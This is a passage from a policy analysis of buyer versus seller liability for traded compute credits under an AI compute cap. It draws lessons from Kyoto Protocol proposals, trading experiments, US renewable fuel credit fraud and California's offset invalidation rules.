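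If nobody inspects, the discount may drive honest sellers away. Suppose S would have to give up computing worth 7 a unit. It gains from selling at 8.80, but at 5.68 it loses 1.32 on each credit and stops selling. Inflated baselines cause the same adverse selection, which the economist George Akerlof made famous as the "market for lemons". B may eventually avoid uninspected credits altogether, and honest sellers can then trade only if inspections are available.

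### The rules proposed for the Kyoto Protocol

Governments and economists argued about liability in detail while working out how countries would trade under the Kyoto Protocol. The allowances covered the five years from 2008 to 2012, and a country could sell some before it knew how many it would need. *International Emissions Trading Rules as a Compliance Tool* (Nordhaus, Danish and colleagues, 2000) defines overselling as selling allowances that the country will later need for its own emissions. A government might oversell deliberately, or because it forecast badly or faced a war or extreme weather late in the period. A UN representative also suggested that submitting and reviewing a country's emissions report might take 38 months.

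Nordhaus and colleagues describe weaknesses in the penalties negotiators were considering for sellers. One penalty would deduct a country's excess emissions from its next allocation, but governments hadn't yet negotiated that allocation, so a country expecting a deduction could bargain for more. A fine might cost less than cutting emissions. Any binding penalty required an amendment to the treaty, and a country could leave the treaty after a year's notice.

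Governments eventually chose to deduct a country's excess from its next allocation, with 30% added, so a country 10 units over its limit would lose 13. Raustiala and Keohane (2009), in *Toward a Post-Kyoto Climate Change Architecture*, compare this to raising next year's mortgage rate for homeowners who can't make their payments, while letting them renegotiate the loan or walk away.

The most cautious proposal was to let countries sell only after proving they had allowances to spare. Nordhaus and colleagues place this at the opposite end of the range from relying on later penalties. *Using emissions trading to regulate global greenhouse gas emissions* (Zhang 2000) objects that this rule would block legitimate trade during the five-year period, and that a country might still need its surplus in the next period.

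Zhang prefers a mixture he calls the "traffic light". Reviewers would check each country every year. While a country's emissions and sales stayed within set margins, its buyers would run no risk. Anyone who bought from it after it went beyond those margins would be liable if it ended up breaking its limit. If it went much too far, it would have to stop selling. This protects buyers who had no warning, but it works only if reviewers update a country's status quickly, and a 38-month review would be far too slow.

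Any form of buyer liability also needs a rule for choosing which credits to cancel. Suppose S sells 30 credits to B in March and 10 to C in November, and 10 of the 40 prove false. If every credit loses a quarter of its value, B loses the equivalent of 7.5 credits and C loses 2.5. Under Zhang's preferred rule, "last in, first out", C loses all 10 because it bought last, when the signs of trouble may already have been visible. This gives buyers a reason to watch S throughout the year and to register their purchases promptly.

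Zhang also discusses shared liability, in which the regulator cancels only some of the oversold units that buyers hold. He would put the heavier burden on the seller, since it has the most control over whether it complies. That argument is strong when the seller decides what its chips do and the buyer has no access to them. But holding the seller liable deters cheating only if somebody can make it pay.

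### Raustiala and Keohane's case for buyer liability

Raustiala and Keohane think nobody can make a powerful country pay, because it could threaten to leave the treaty or put pressure on the governments that wanted to punish it. But most buyers would be companies in democracies with strong courts, and their own governments could force them to replace bad permits. Buyer liability would therefore put the cost on companies that governments could force to pay it.

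Under Raustiala and Keohane's plan, assessors would compare each country's emissions with its limit every year and assign one value to all the permits sold from that country. Suppose Chinese companies sell 100 permits and China exceeds its limit by 20. Each permit would cover only 0.8 units of emissions, so a buyer holding 30 could cover 24 units and would have to find 6 elsewhere. An honest power company in Xi'an would lose as much per permit as one that cheated in Shanghai. Raustiala and Keohane see this unfairness as useful, because honest sellers would press their government to catch the cheats. With a single value, buyers also wouldn't have to judge thousands of obscure companies.

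Sellers are motivated by the need to protect their reputation, as governments are when they want to keep selling bonds. How well this works depends on how long the market will last. Suppose seller S sells 30 credits a year at 10 each and gives up computing worth 6 for each credit, for an honest profit of 120. If S cheats this year, it keeps the computing and gains another 180, but faces a 1/4 chance that the regulator catches it and nobody buys from it again. In a permanent market, with future money discounted at 10% a year, the lost profits would be worth 1,200 today. The expected loss is a quarter of that, 300, which exceeds the gain of 180, so S stays honest. If the market will last only three years after this one, the lost profits are worth about 298 and the expected loss is about 75, so S cheats.

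Raustiala and Keohane accept that this incentive tends to vanish when sellers don't expect many more years of revenue. They expected emissions trading to last two or three decades at most. A developer that hopes to gain a decisive lead in AI within three years might care much less about its reputation as a seller.

Raustiala and Keohane think it unlikely that one seller's bad permits would leave many buyers short at once, because the permits would lose only part of their value and careful buyers would hold spares. They worry more that governments would rescue the buyers by loosening their limits or compensating them. Buyers who expected a rescue would go back to buying the cheapest permits. Raustiala and Keohane consider this probably the most serious weakness of their plan and want laws that forbid such help.

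Kerr (1998), in *Enforcing Compliance*, reaches the opposite conclusion about trade between countries with limits. She argues that buyer liability is worthwhile only if buyers are better than an international body at monitoring sellers or responding to cheating, and if fear of losses doesn't drive too many buyers away. A company that buys Russian permits can do very little about Russia's national emissions. It could pay experts to monitor them, but an international body could do the same work once for everybody.

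Kerr would make sellers liable and add an entry test. Countries with good monitoring and enforcement could sell in advance, while the rest could sell only after their emissions were certified at the end of the period. But for individual projects in countries without emissions limits, she favours buyer liability, because the buyer often helps to finance the project and can see whether it works. A buyer that isn't liable may also overlook a false claim in return for cheaper credits.

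Kerr disagrees with Raustiala and Keohane mainly about whether penalties on a selling country would work. She thinks that threatening to cut the country's future allowances or its access to the market would be reasonably credible. If she is right, there is little need to make buyers liable too. But seller liability offers no protection if a powerful country can negotiate its way out of the penalty.

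### Whether buyer liability shrinks the market

Rehdanz and Tol's *On National and International Trade in Greenhouse Gas Emission Permits* compares the rules in a model of two countries. A country that cuts its emissions by R pays αR², where α is 2 for the buyer and 1 for the seller. If the buyer has to cut 200 units and the seller 50, and there is no risk of false permits, the seller cuts an extra 116.7 units and sells them.

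Under buyer liability, the buyer expects some permits to be void and plans for this, while under seller liability, the seller cuts emissions by more than it sells, as a safety margin. Rehdanz and Tol compare a 25% chance that a permit is void with a 25% safety margin, and conclude that buyer liability restricts the market more. Their equations give the first three rows below. The last row applies the same equations to a larger safety margin.

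| Rule | Permits sold | Reductions the buyer can count |
|---|---|---|
| No risk | 116.7 | 116.7 |
| Buyer liability, 25% of permits void | 117.6 | 88.2 |
| Seller liability, 25% safety margin | 94.7 | 94.7 |
| Seller liability, 33% safety margin | 88.2 | 88.2 |

The buyer can count fewer reductions under buyer liability than under seller liability with a 25% margin because that margin is too small to match the risk that a quarter of permits are void. At that rate, the buyer needs four permits for every three that count, which is a margin of 33%. With a 33% margin, seller liability gives the same result as buyer liability, so the model doesn't show that buyer liability shrinks trade more. If it does in practice, the cause must be something else, such as the cost of checking sellers or buyers' fear of large losses.

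### What happened in the laboratory

Two experiments that Cason reviews suggest the ability to check sellers matters a great deal. In Cason's own experiment, published in 2003, participants traded permits under buyer liability, and sellers could spend money to make their promised reductions more reliable. In half of the sessions, nobody else could see this spending. In the other half, a seller could invite an inspection, which was free and always accurate. Permits without an inspection sold at a discount, so sellers had a reason to invite one. Sellers in these sessions also spent more on reliability, and the market was more efficient.

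Godby and Shogren's 2008 study compared buyer and seller liability without offering inspections. Sellers could build a reputation because trading continued for an unknown number of rounds. Even so, prices and sales were much lower under buyer liability, and the market often failed. Cason saw something similar in his sessions without inspections, and he tentatively concludes that buyer liability needs trustworthy inspections to work.

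The two experiments differed in other ways, so inspections may not explain the whole difference. Real inspections also cost money and are sometimes wrong. The way researchers describe a task can change the result too. In another of Cason's experiments, participants who imagined running a power station filed fewer truthful reports than those who traded abstract permits. The description made as much difference as changing the audit rate from 25% to 50%. These experiments are a better guide to which rules depend on each other than to the size of their effects.

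A market in identified chips that inspectors have sealed would be the compute market most like Cason's sessions with inspections. A market in credits for a general reduction across all of S's data centres would be closer to Godby and Shogren's, in which buyers had little to rely on except reputation.

### Escrow, reserves, insurance and shared liability

Since S can pay only 20, the regulator could take security before the sale. With an escrow account, a third party holds the price until the regulator has confirmed S's reduction. If S cheats, it loses the 10 in the account and the 20 it can pay. This total of 30 is still less than the necessary 40, so S would also have to post a bond of 10 for each credit, perhaps with a bank's guarantee. Zhang warns that sellers who can't receive their money until the end of the period will wait until then to sell. He suggests holding back only part of the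 price.

The regulator could hold back credits instead of money. Suppose S expects to use 70 of its 100 units and has to keep 6 of the spare 30 in reserve, leaving 24 to sell. If it uses 75 by mistake, the reserve covers the extra 5. But if it never meant to cut its use and uses all 100, the reserve covers only 6 of the extra 30, and the 24 credits it sold are false. As Zhang points out, a reserve discourages small violations but not large ones, because the most S can lose is the reserve.

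Insurance would spread the cost more widely. S would buy a policy that replaced any false credits, and reliable sellers would pay lower premiums than risky ones. B could then treat all insured credits as equally good. Zhang doubts that insurers would offer this on a large scale, because S decides whether to cheat, and most insurance covers events outside the customer's control. An insurer would probably want its own inspectors and the right to recover its losses from S.

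With shared liability, S pays a penalty and B replaces some of the false credits. If B has to replace half, its expected loss when q is 1/4 is 0.60 per credit instead of 1.20. This hardly affects S, because B will still pay 9.40 and the penalty needed to deter S falls only from 40 to 37.6. Kerr also warns that unclear shared responsibility can weaken the penalties, though the scheme could avoid this by fixing each side's share in advance.

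Better detection helps more than any of these measures. If q rises to 0.9, a penalty of just over 11 deters S, and S can pay that without a bond, a reserve or an insurer.

### Why a replacement can come too late for compute

Replacing false credits works fairly well for greenhouse gases, because warming depends mostly on the total that has built up in the atmosphere. If one country emits 30 tonnes too many this year and another cuts an extra 30 tonnes next year, the climate ends up in nearly the same state as if the excess had never been emitted.

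Suppose B trains a model with 130 units in 2027, and in 2028 an auditor discovers that S's 30 credits were false. B buys 30 replacement credits from another developer, D, which cuts its use from 100 to 70. Total use over the two years now equals what the cap allowed. But B still has its model and may already have used it to develop the next one. If a dangerous ability appears only in training runs above 120 units, D's reduction comes too late to prevent it.

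How much the delay matters depends on the scheme's purpose. If the aim is to save electricity, a replacement in 2028 is about as good as the original reduction. If the aim is to slow AI research overall, a late replacement might even do more. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, the 30 units that D gives up in 2028 could have done as much work as 90 units in 2027. But if the regulator wanted to stop a particular kind of model from being built, and one was built anyway, neither a later purchase nor a fine can undo that.

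For such a scheme, the registry should verify credits before B uses them. In the simplest version, S cuts its use in 2027, the registry checks the evidence early in 2028, and B then gets its 30 units. Better algorithms would have made those units more productive by then, but shorter periods would reduce this problem. With a three-month delay, 30 units would do the work of about 39, so the registry could issue 23 credits instead of 30 to compensate. Under a cap, S couldn't make up the lost work later in the year because it would have given up the allowances it needed.

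The registry could go further and release credits weekly while inspectors or meters confirmed that S's sealed chips were still off. The number of false units that B could use before anyone noticed would then be at most

credits per year × weeks to discover the fraud / 52

If it took eight weeks to discover that S had switched the chips back on, B would have used fewer than 5 false units instead of 30. But B's supply could stop in the middle of a training run, so B would probably arrange a second seller or keep some of its own allowances in reserve. B would also have a reason to choose S carefully, as under buyer liability, but it would bear the loss before it had done most of the computing.

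If the registry discovers a false credit only after B has finished training, the regulator could forbid B from releasing the model or building on it until B replaces the credit. That would limit B's benefit from the extra compute, but it wouldn't help if B had already published the model or somebody had stolen a copy.

### Trade between firms in one country

The case for seller liability is strongest when S and B answer to the same regulator and courts. S knows what its chips are doing, the regulator can demand its records, and a court can seize its assets. The US sulphur dioxide market held sellers liable, and Raustiala and Keohane cite Scott Barrett's finding that compliance in 2006 was 100%. B is a rival of S and has little chance of seeing inside S's data centres, so cancelling B's credits could ruin an honest company's project because of S's fraud.

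Supporters of buyer liability can reply that B will otherwise buy the cheapest credits without checking them. S might also be a small company with few assets, or one that a larger developer set up to sell credits and then go bankrupt. B has money, technical staff and the power to refuse a deal, so it could insist on a bond and an inspection before it pays.

The regulator can also insist on both, and it has better access to S than B does. For trade within one country, seller liability with a bond and verification before use therefore looks like the better choice. B should still lose credits that it knew were false or had clear reason to doubt, so that it can't profit by helping S cheat.

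### Trade between states

The case for buyer liability is much stronger when credits are traded between countries. American and Chinese courts can't easily penalize developers in each other's countries, but each government can tell its own developers that a foreign credit no longer counts. If all of a country's credits lost value together, its honest developers would also have a reason to demand better enforcement at home.

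The opposing argument is that B would be liable for something it can't observe. A company might inspect the sealed hall where its credits came from, but it can't search a foreign country for secret data centres. An honest government might also refuse inspections to protect military secrets, so buyers couldn't treat a refusal as proof of cheating. And B's government would have to stop one of its leading developers from using a model because another country had lied. Few governments would want to do that during a race, which makes the rescue that Raustiala and Keohane feared even more likely.

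Buyer liability is probably still the easier rule to enforce between states, since it doesn't depend on punishing a foreign government. But it can't undo a completed training run, so states that trade would need to verify small batches of credits before anyone uses them. If they can't agree on the inspections this requires, it would be safer to keep separate limits and not trade. Without trade, a developer could still hide some of its computing, but its false report wouldn't allow a developer in another country to compute more.

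## How buyer liability has worked for fuel and carbon credits

Two American programmes, a national one for renewable fuel and a Californian one for carbon offsets, have held buyers liable for false credits for more than ten years. They show how companies behave when they may have to replace credits they bought, but they can't show how buyer liability would work between governments that don't trust each other.

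### How a fuel credit works

The Renewable Fuel Standard, which began in 2006, requires a certain amount of the fuel sold in the United States to be renewable. Each year the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the renewable share that refiners and importers of petrol and diesel must meet. A company that makes biodiesel or ethanol gives each batch Renewable Identification Numbers (RINs). Refiners can buy the fuel with its RINs or buy the RINs alone, and they retire RINs to show they have met their share. If the share is 10%, a refiner that produces 1 billion gallons must retire 100 million RINs.

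A Renewable Identification Number (RIN) represents fuel that somebody made, so nobody has to estimate a baseline, and the buyer mainly needs to know whether the fuel exists. EPA's *RFS Renewable Identification Number (RIN) Quality Assurance Program* (2014) describes the original liability rule as "buyer beware". Anyone who resold or used an invalid RIN was liable, and each company had to decide how carefully to check.

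### The Clean Green Fuel fraud

Rodney Hailey registered his company, Clean Green Fuel, with EPA as a biodiesel producer near Baltimore. Between March 2009 and December 2010 he sold more than 35 million RINs, according to trial evidence reported in Biodiesel Magazine's *RIN defrauder Hailey sentenced to more than 12 years in prison*. The RINs were supposed to represent 23 million gallons of biodiesel, but Hailey had made up the production figures. DOJ's *Owner of "Clean Green Fuel" Convicted of Scheme to Violate EPA Regulations* (2012) puts the value of the false claims at $9 million, or about 26 cents per RIN.

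Federal prosecutors charged Hailey in October 2011, and he was convicted the following June. By then his customers had already used the RINs. EPA sent violation notices to 24 companies, and Goode's *Energy License Fines Fuel Industry Ire* named Shell, ExxonMobil and Morgan Stanley among those that might owe millions of dollars in fines. EPA later settled with 30 refiners, importers and exporters over RINs from Clean Green Fuel and a second company, Absolute Fuels, according to Advanced Biofuels USA's *EPA Levies Administrative Fines for Invalid Biodiesel RINs*. An honest buyer could end up paying for the false RIN, a valid replacement and a fine. Jones Day's *EPA Finalizes Renewable Identification Number Quality Assurance Program* (2014) reports that some buyers sued the traders who had sold them the RINs.

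These buyers had money and technical staff, and they were legally liable the whole time Hailey was selling. He still sold RINs for 21 months, probably because buyers had seen little sign before 2011 that anyone would discover false ones.

EPA soon accused other producers. *Case No. 3* (Kotrba, 2012) reported a notice against Green Diesel, a Houston company. *Legal Alert* (JD Supra, 2013) described another against e-Biofuels, which EPA said had claimed RINs for biodiesel it never produced. EPA's *Triton Energy, LLC Clean Air Act Notice of Violation* summarised a later notice, which alleged that about 98% of one company's RINs over three years were invalid.

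| Company | Invalid RINs (alleged, except for Clean Green Fuel) | Time from the first one to a public accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Green Fuel | More than 35 million | About 2½ years |
| Green Diesel | More than 60 million | Less than 2 years |
| e-Biofuels | About 34 million | About 3½ years |
| Triton Energy | About 39 million | About 5 years |

In a compute market, even the shortest of these delays would give B time to finish a training run and release the model.

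### Small producers lose their customers

After EPA penalized buyers, they became much more careful. EPA reports that some bought RINs only from producers they trusted, and some began auditing fuel plants themselves. There were too many plants for each buyer to visit them all, so the smallest producers had trouble selling their RINs and trade slowed.

Small producers were at a disadvantage even if they were honest, because an audit costs about the same however many RINs it covers. Suppose a RIN sells for 30 cents and an audit costs $10,000. The audit adds a tenth of a cent per RIN for a producer that sells 10 million RINs, but 10 cents, a third of the price, for one that sells 100,000. If ten refiners each insist on their own audit, the small producer's RINs aren't worth buying, because the audits cost $1 per RIN.

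### Quality assurance plans

In 2014 EPA introduced a voluntary scheme in which one audit could serve every buyer. An independent auditor follows an EPA-approved plan to check the producer's raw materials, whether they could have yielded the reported volume of fuel, and whether the producer's RINs match that volume. This is the same kind of test as adding up the chip-hours at a data centre. Such an audit would probably have exposed Hailey quickly, because making 23 million gallons of biodiesel requires buying a great deal of oil or fat.

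EPA tried two versions of its audit program for RINs. In the stricter one, the auditor monitored the plant continuously and had to replace invalid RINs if the producer didn't. The auditor's liability was capped at 2% of the RINs it had verified that year and in the previous four. In the other version, the auditor checked the plant and its records every quarter, and the buyer remained responsible for replacing invalid RINs. Four auditors signed up informally to offer the strict version, but only one used it. The strict version accounted for less than a fifth of the nearly 480 million RINs that auditors had checked or were checking by February 2014.

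Auditors found it expensive to keep replacement RINs or money in reserve, and small producers feared they couldn't afford the service. Refiners doubted that the extra safety was worth the price. EPA dropped the strict version at the end of 2014 and kept a single plan similar to the cheaper one.

Under that plan, a buyer can avoid a fine for an invalid RIN if it shows that all of the following were probably true:

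- An auditor had verified the RIN under an approved plan.
- The buyer didn't know, or have reason to know, that the RIN was invalid when it sold or used it.
- The buyer or auditor told EPA within five business days of finding out.
- The buyer didn't cause the problem.
- The buyer had no financial interest in the producer.
- The buyer corrected its records if it had used the RIN.

This defence is not available for unaudited RINs, however honest the buyer was. It also doesn't excuse the buyer from replacing an invalid RIN. The producer has to replace it first, but if it doesn't, the duty passes to the company that used the RIN. Refiners objected that they shouldn't have to pay for somebody else's wrongdoing. EPA replied that a buyer who might have to replace a RIN would monitor the auditor.

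Making buyers liable for invalid credits is a sensible answer to lenient auditors, because a buyer that stands to lose money can refuse renewable fuel credits (RINs) verified by an auditor it doesn't trust.

To encourage purchases from small producers, EPA also excused each refiner from replacing some invalid audited RINs for 2014 to 2016, up to 2% of its yearly obligation. If a refiner needed 100 million RINs and 5 million of its audited ones were invalid, it had to replace 3 million.

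### Fuel fraud since the reform

It is hard to tell how much fraud the new audits prevented. EPA says Triton produced invalid RINs until March 2015, well after auditors had begun informal checks. EPA's page on the case lists a document called "Triton Energy Affirmative Defense", which suggests that auditors had approved at least some of those RINs.

Some later cases were smaller. In 2021 EPA accused Elliot Global Partners of generating about 5.8 million invalid RINs. Its 2022 settlement with Quad County Corn Processors required the company to retire about 438,000 RINs and pay $320,000. In 2024 Colonial agreed to buy and retire more than 9 million RINs, at an estimated cost of $12.2 million (Biodiesel Magazine, 2024). That case seems to have concerned Colonial's own obligations as an importer rather than fuel that didn't exist. The smaller numbers are consistent with better checking, but they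 exclude any undiscovered fraud.

EPA's *Civil Enforcement of the Renewable Fuel Standard Program* says tips from other participants led the agency to Chemoil, which agreed to pay a $27 million penalty in one of EPA's largest cases. A compute regulator could benefit from similar tips, since B and the other developers compete with S for staff and chips and may notice when S's claims seem wrong.

### California's invalidation rule

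California's cap-and-trade scheme began in 2013. Until 2020, companies could cover up to 8% of their emissions with offsets, which are baseline credits from projects outside the cap. These projects include managed forests, dairies that capture methane from manure, and plants that destroy old refrigerants. An outside auditor checks each project, and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues the credits.

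Under its regulation as it stood in 2024, CARB can invalidate a credit if the project overstated its reductions by more than 5%, broke an environmental, health or safety law while earning the credit, or received credits from another programme for the same period. CARB usually has eight years to act. This falls to three years if a different auditor re-checks the project, or checks its next report, and approves it.

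A company that has used an invalid credit has six months to replace it with a valid credit or an allowance. If the company has gone out of business, the project's operator must replace it. CARB removes unused invalid credits from their holders' accounts. When only some of a project's credits are invalid, the companies that used them share the loss in proportion to the number they used. Suppose a project received 100 credits for 80 tonnes of reductions, and company B used 30 of them. Company B then has to replace 6, regardless of when it bought them.

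As an important exception, the forest owner rather than the user has to replace any forest credits issued by 1 July 2014 that prove invalid.

### The Arkansas refrigerant case

CARB first used its power against credits from an incinerator in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the company Clean Harbors destroyed refrigerants and other gases that damage the ozone layer. These gases also warm the climate far more than carbon dioxide does. The problem was the plant's brine, a salty waste liquid. On 2 February 2012 Clean Harbors received a report in which federal inspectors said it might be breaking the law by not treating the brine as hazardous waste. It changed its practice the next day, according to O'Brien and Kempf (2014).

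In May 2014 CARB began reviewing 4.4 million credits from the plant. ICIS's *US* (2014) reports that in October CARB proposed to invalidate 231,154 of them. Ecosystem Marketplace's *Despite Market Outcry, California Voids Some Carbon Offsets* (2014) explains that in November CARB cancelled 88,955, all from one project, and spared a second project whose credits did not date from the period of the violation. At that year's average price for these credits, the cancelled credits were worth about $860,000.

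CARB's decision didn't depend on how much gas the plant had destroyed. A buyer would have needed to know about a federal inspection of waste brine to foresee it. Clean Harbors, which handled the brine, left the market, telling ICIS that it would stop destroying gases for California projects whatever CARB decided.

Ecosystem Marketplace's *Invalidation Risk Still Shadows California Offsets Market* (2015) quotes traders who supported the rule but found its limits unclear. At the time, a project could lose a whole reporting period's credits over a violation that lasted one day. The 2024 text limits the loss to the period of the violation, but only for some types of project.

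CARB's *Offset Credit Invalidation* lists five later investigations, up to 2022, all involving dairy farms. One shows that credits can be investigated over a legal problem even when the emissions reductions are real. In its *Final Determination* (2016) on Bos Dairy in Indiana, CARB accepted that the dairy had reduced its emissions but questioned whether it had lacked an air-quality permit. Indiana's regulator said that the rules had confused many farms and that Bos Dairy had not broken them. CARB cancelled none of the 15,070 credits, though it had blocked trading in them for more than four months.

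The environmental group EDF (2020) defends buyer liability, arguing that California made the risk easier for buyers to understand by stating in advance what could invalidate credits. The published rule let companies write contracts and buy insurance, but traders in 2015 still disagreed about what counted as a violation.

### What buyers paid to avoid the risk

Sellers responded by offering guaranteed credits, known as Golden California Carbon Offsets, which they promised to replace if CARB cancelled them. The Climate Trust reported that these cost 8% to 11% ($0.80 to $1.10) more than ordinary credits. Ecosystem Marketplace found a premium of 12% to 13%, based on a small number of responses. Buyers could also take out insurance, which mattered to California's investor-owned utilities because they were not allowed to bear the risk themselves, according to Ecosystem Marketplace's *CAR, Insurer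 Parhelion Join Forces To Cover California Offset Invalidation Risk*.

A 10% premium makes financial sense for a buyer that expects CARB to cancel one credit in ten, if a replacement costs about as much as the original credit. But CARB cancelled fewer than one in a thousand of the 159 million credits in the scheme's first eight years, according to a finding cited in Robinson (2026), *Transaction Costs of Emissions Offsets*. Buyers may have overestimated the risk, or they may have been willing to pay extra for certainty.

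More recent prices suggest that they now worry much less. The table shows the midpoint between buyers' and sellers' prices at the end of July 2026, based on broker quotes in *Offset Pricing Monthly Market Digest* (Six, 2026).

| Type of credit | CARB has 8 years to cancel | CARB has 3 years to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| No direct environmental benefit to California | $17.93 | $18.00 |
| Direct environmental benefit to California | $23.00 | $23.15 |

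Shortening the buyer's risk by five years adds 7 to 15 cents to a credit's price, which is less than the gap between bid and ask prices. This premium isn't perfectly comparable with the earlier ones, because a guarantee covers the buyer for the whole period, while a shorter deadline removes only the later years of risk. Buyers paid about $5 more for a credit with a direct benefit to California, because the law limits how many credits they can use without one. The quotes don't separate forest credits from dairy credits. Buyers seem to pay much more for features that affect whether the state will accept a credit than for evidence that it represents a real reduction.

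Some companies avoided offsets. The farming company JG Boswell said in 2015 that it would buy none until the invalidation risk was gone. Robinson finds that offsets cost 17% to 19% less than allowances from 2013 to 2020, yet only 39% to 60% of companies used any, depending on the period. Most of those that did bought as many as they were allowed.

The risk of cancellation alone doesn't justify staying out of the offset market. If one credit in a thousand were cancelled and a replacement cost $20, a buyer would lose 2 cents per credit on average, while the discount was at least $2.30. Robinson estimates that the typical company behaved as if entering the market cost $37,000 to $56,000 per compliance period, however many credits it bought. Large companies were more likely to take part because they could spread that cost over more credits.

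Robinson can't say whether the cost came from staff time, fear of cancellation or concern about bad publicity. Buyer liability probably adds to the cost, because a buyer that may have to replace a credit has more reason to learn how to judge a project. If so, the duty to check kept small buyers out of California's market, much as it had kept small sellers out of the fuel market.

### Buyers with no duty to replace

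Many companies also buy carbon credits voluntarily, to support claims such as carbon neutrality. They seldom have to replace a credit that turns out to be worthless.

Some voluntary buyers pay more for quality. Buyers retired 168 million carbon credits in 2025, according to Sylvera, a company that rates them. Ethical Marketing News' *Sylvera State of Carbon Credits 2025* reports that tree-planting credits rated BBB+ or better sold for about $26 a tonne, compared with $14 for lower-rated ones. No law explains that difference, though nearly a quarter of the year's retirements were linked to compliance schemes. Buyers may have feared embarrassment or cared about the result.

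Even so, only 31% of the credits that buyers retired had such a rating. Sylvera sells ratings, so it has an interest in showing that they matter. Its total also covers buyers of every size, so the largest companies may have chosen better or worse credits than average. But the figure suggests that, without a duty to replace bad credits, buyers choose the best-rated ones in a minority of purchases.

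### What buyer liability caught and what it missed

Buyer liability worked best against the sale of RINs for fuel that didn't exist. After the first prosecutions, refiners refused to deal with producers they couldn't check, which must have made such RINs harder to sell. In the California cases described above, however, liability determined who paid after officials, not buyers, had found a problem. Federal inspectors raised the problem with the Arkansas brine, and an Indiana regulator's letter appears to have prompted the Bos Dairy investigation.

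Buyer liability had much less effect on generous baselines. None of the six investigations on CARB's list involved a forest project, although Probst and colleagues found no detectable reductions from the American forest projects they reviewed.

The invalidation rule explains why. When CARB checks whether a project overstated its reductions, it uses the method it had already approved for that type of project. Suppose the approved baseline for a forest is 100 tonnes of carbon per hectare, and the land has always held 130. The owner gets credit for 30 tonnes without changing anything, and CARB can check the calculation and find no overstatement. If CARB later adopts a stricter method, the update is not a reason under its regulation to invalidate credits issued under the old one.

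Keeping old credits valid when a regulator revises its methods is fair to buyers, who can't predict the changes. If every improvement could cancel old credits, companies might stop buying from good projects as well. But the public then suffers the consequences of the regulator's mistake. A better response is to apply the new baseline to future credits and lower the cap to make up for the excess already issued.

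The same gap would appear in a compute market with baselines. If an electricity shortage makes 25 of S's 30 credits empty, S's chip records are still accurate and S has still followed the rules. B would not have to replace those credits, so it has no reason to ask about S's electricity supply.

### A market with a handful of traders

The fuel market's trouble with small producers would matter less for AI, because checking a data centre might be expensive but would cost little compared with the value of a large developer's credits. But if five developers each inspected the other four, there would be 20 inspections, and each would give a rival access to sensitive information. Five shared audits, one for each developer, would replace them. A compute regulator could therefore copy EPA's quality assurance plans but assign the auditors itself.

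EPA's defence for honest buyers would also be useful, particularly the duty to report a problem within five days. Its rule against financial ties might exclude some trades, since a developer could not use the defence for credits from another developer in which it owned shares.

Replacing false credits would be harder in a compute market than in either existing market. A refiner can buy RINs from many producers, and a Californian company can use an ordinary allowance instead. Suppose the only sellers of compute credits are S, with 30, and another developer, D, with 10. If all of S's credits prove false, B can't replace them all, because D has only 10 and may already have sold them.

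Insurance pools have the same weakness. Quebec, whose carbon market is linked to California's, holds back 4% of its offsets to cover invalid credits and carbon that forests release. That can work when a programme has many small projects. But with 40 credits on sale, a 4% pool would hold 1.6 credits, and covering a single fraud by S would take 30. EPA's strict plan would not have helped much either, because an auditor that had verified 40 credits a year for five years would be liable for at most 2% of those 200, or 4 credits.

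The regulator could instead deduct the missing 30 units from B's allowance for the following year. That wouldn't require another seller, but it would cut B, a leading developer, from 100 units to 70 because of someone else's fraud. CARB could cancel $860,000 worth of credits without stopping any large company's work. A compute regulator would face much more pressure not to enforce the rule, and buyers who expected that would check credits less carefully.

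B is also less able than a refiner to avoid a doubtful seller. If S is the only developer with enough credits for B's project, B would have to give up the project to refuse them. This is another reason to hold S liable within one country and to verify its credits before B can use them.

The grounds for cancelling a compute credit should be narrower than California's. Undeclared chips, altered meter readings and double sales all make the claimed reduction false, so they should make the credit invalid. If S breaks a noise limit with a backup generator, its 30 units are still unused, so the regulator should fine S and leave B's credits valid.
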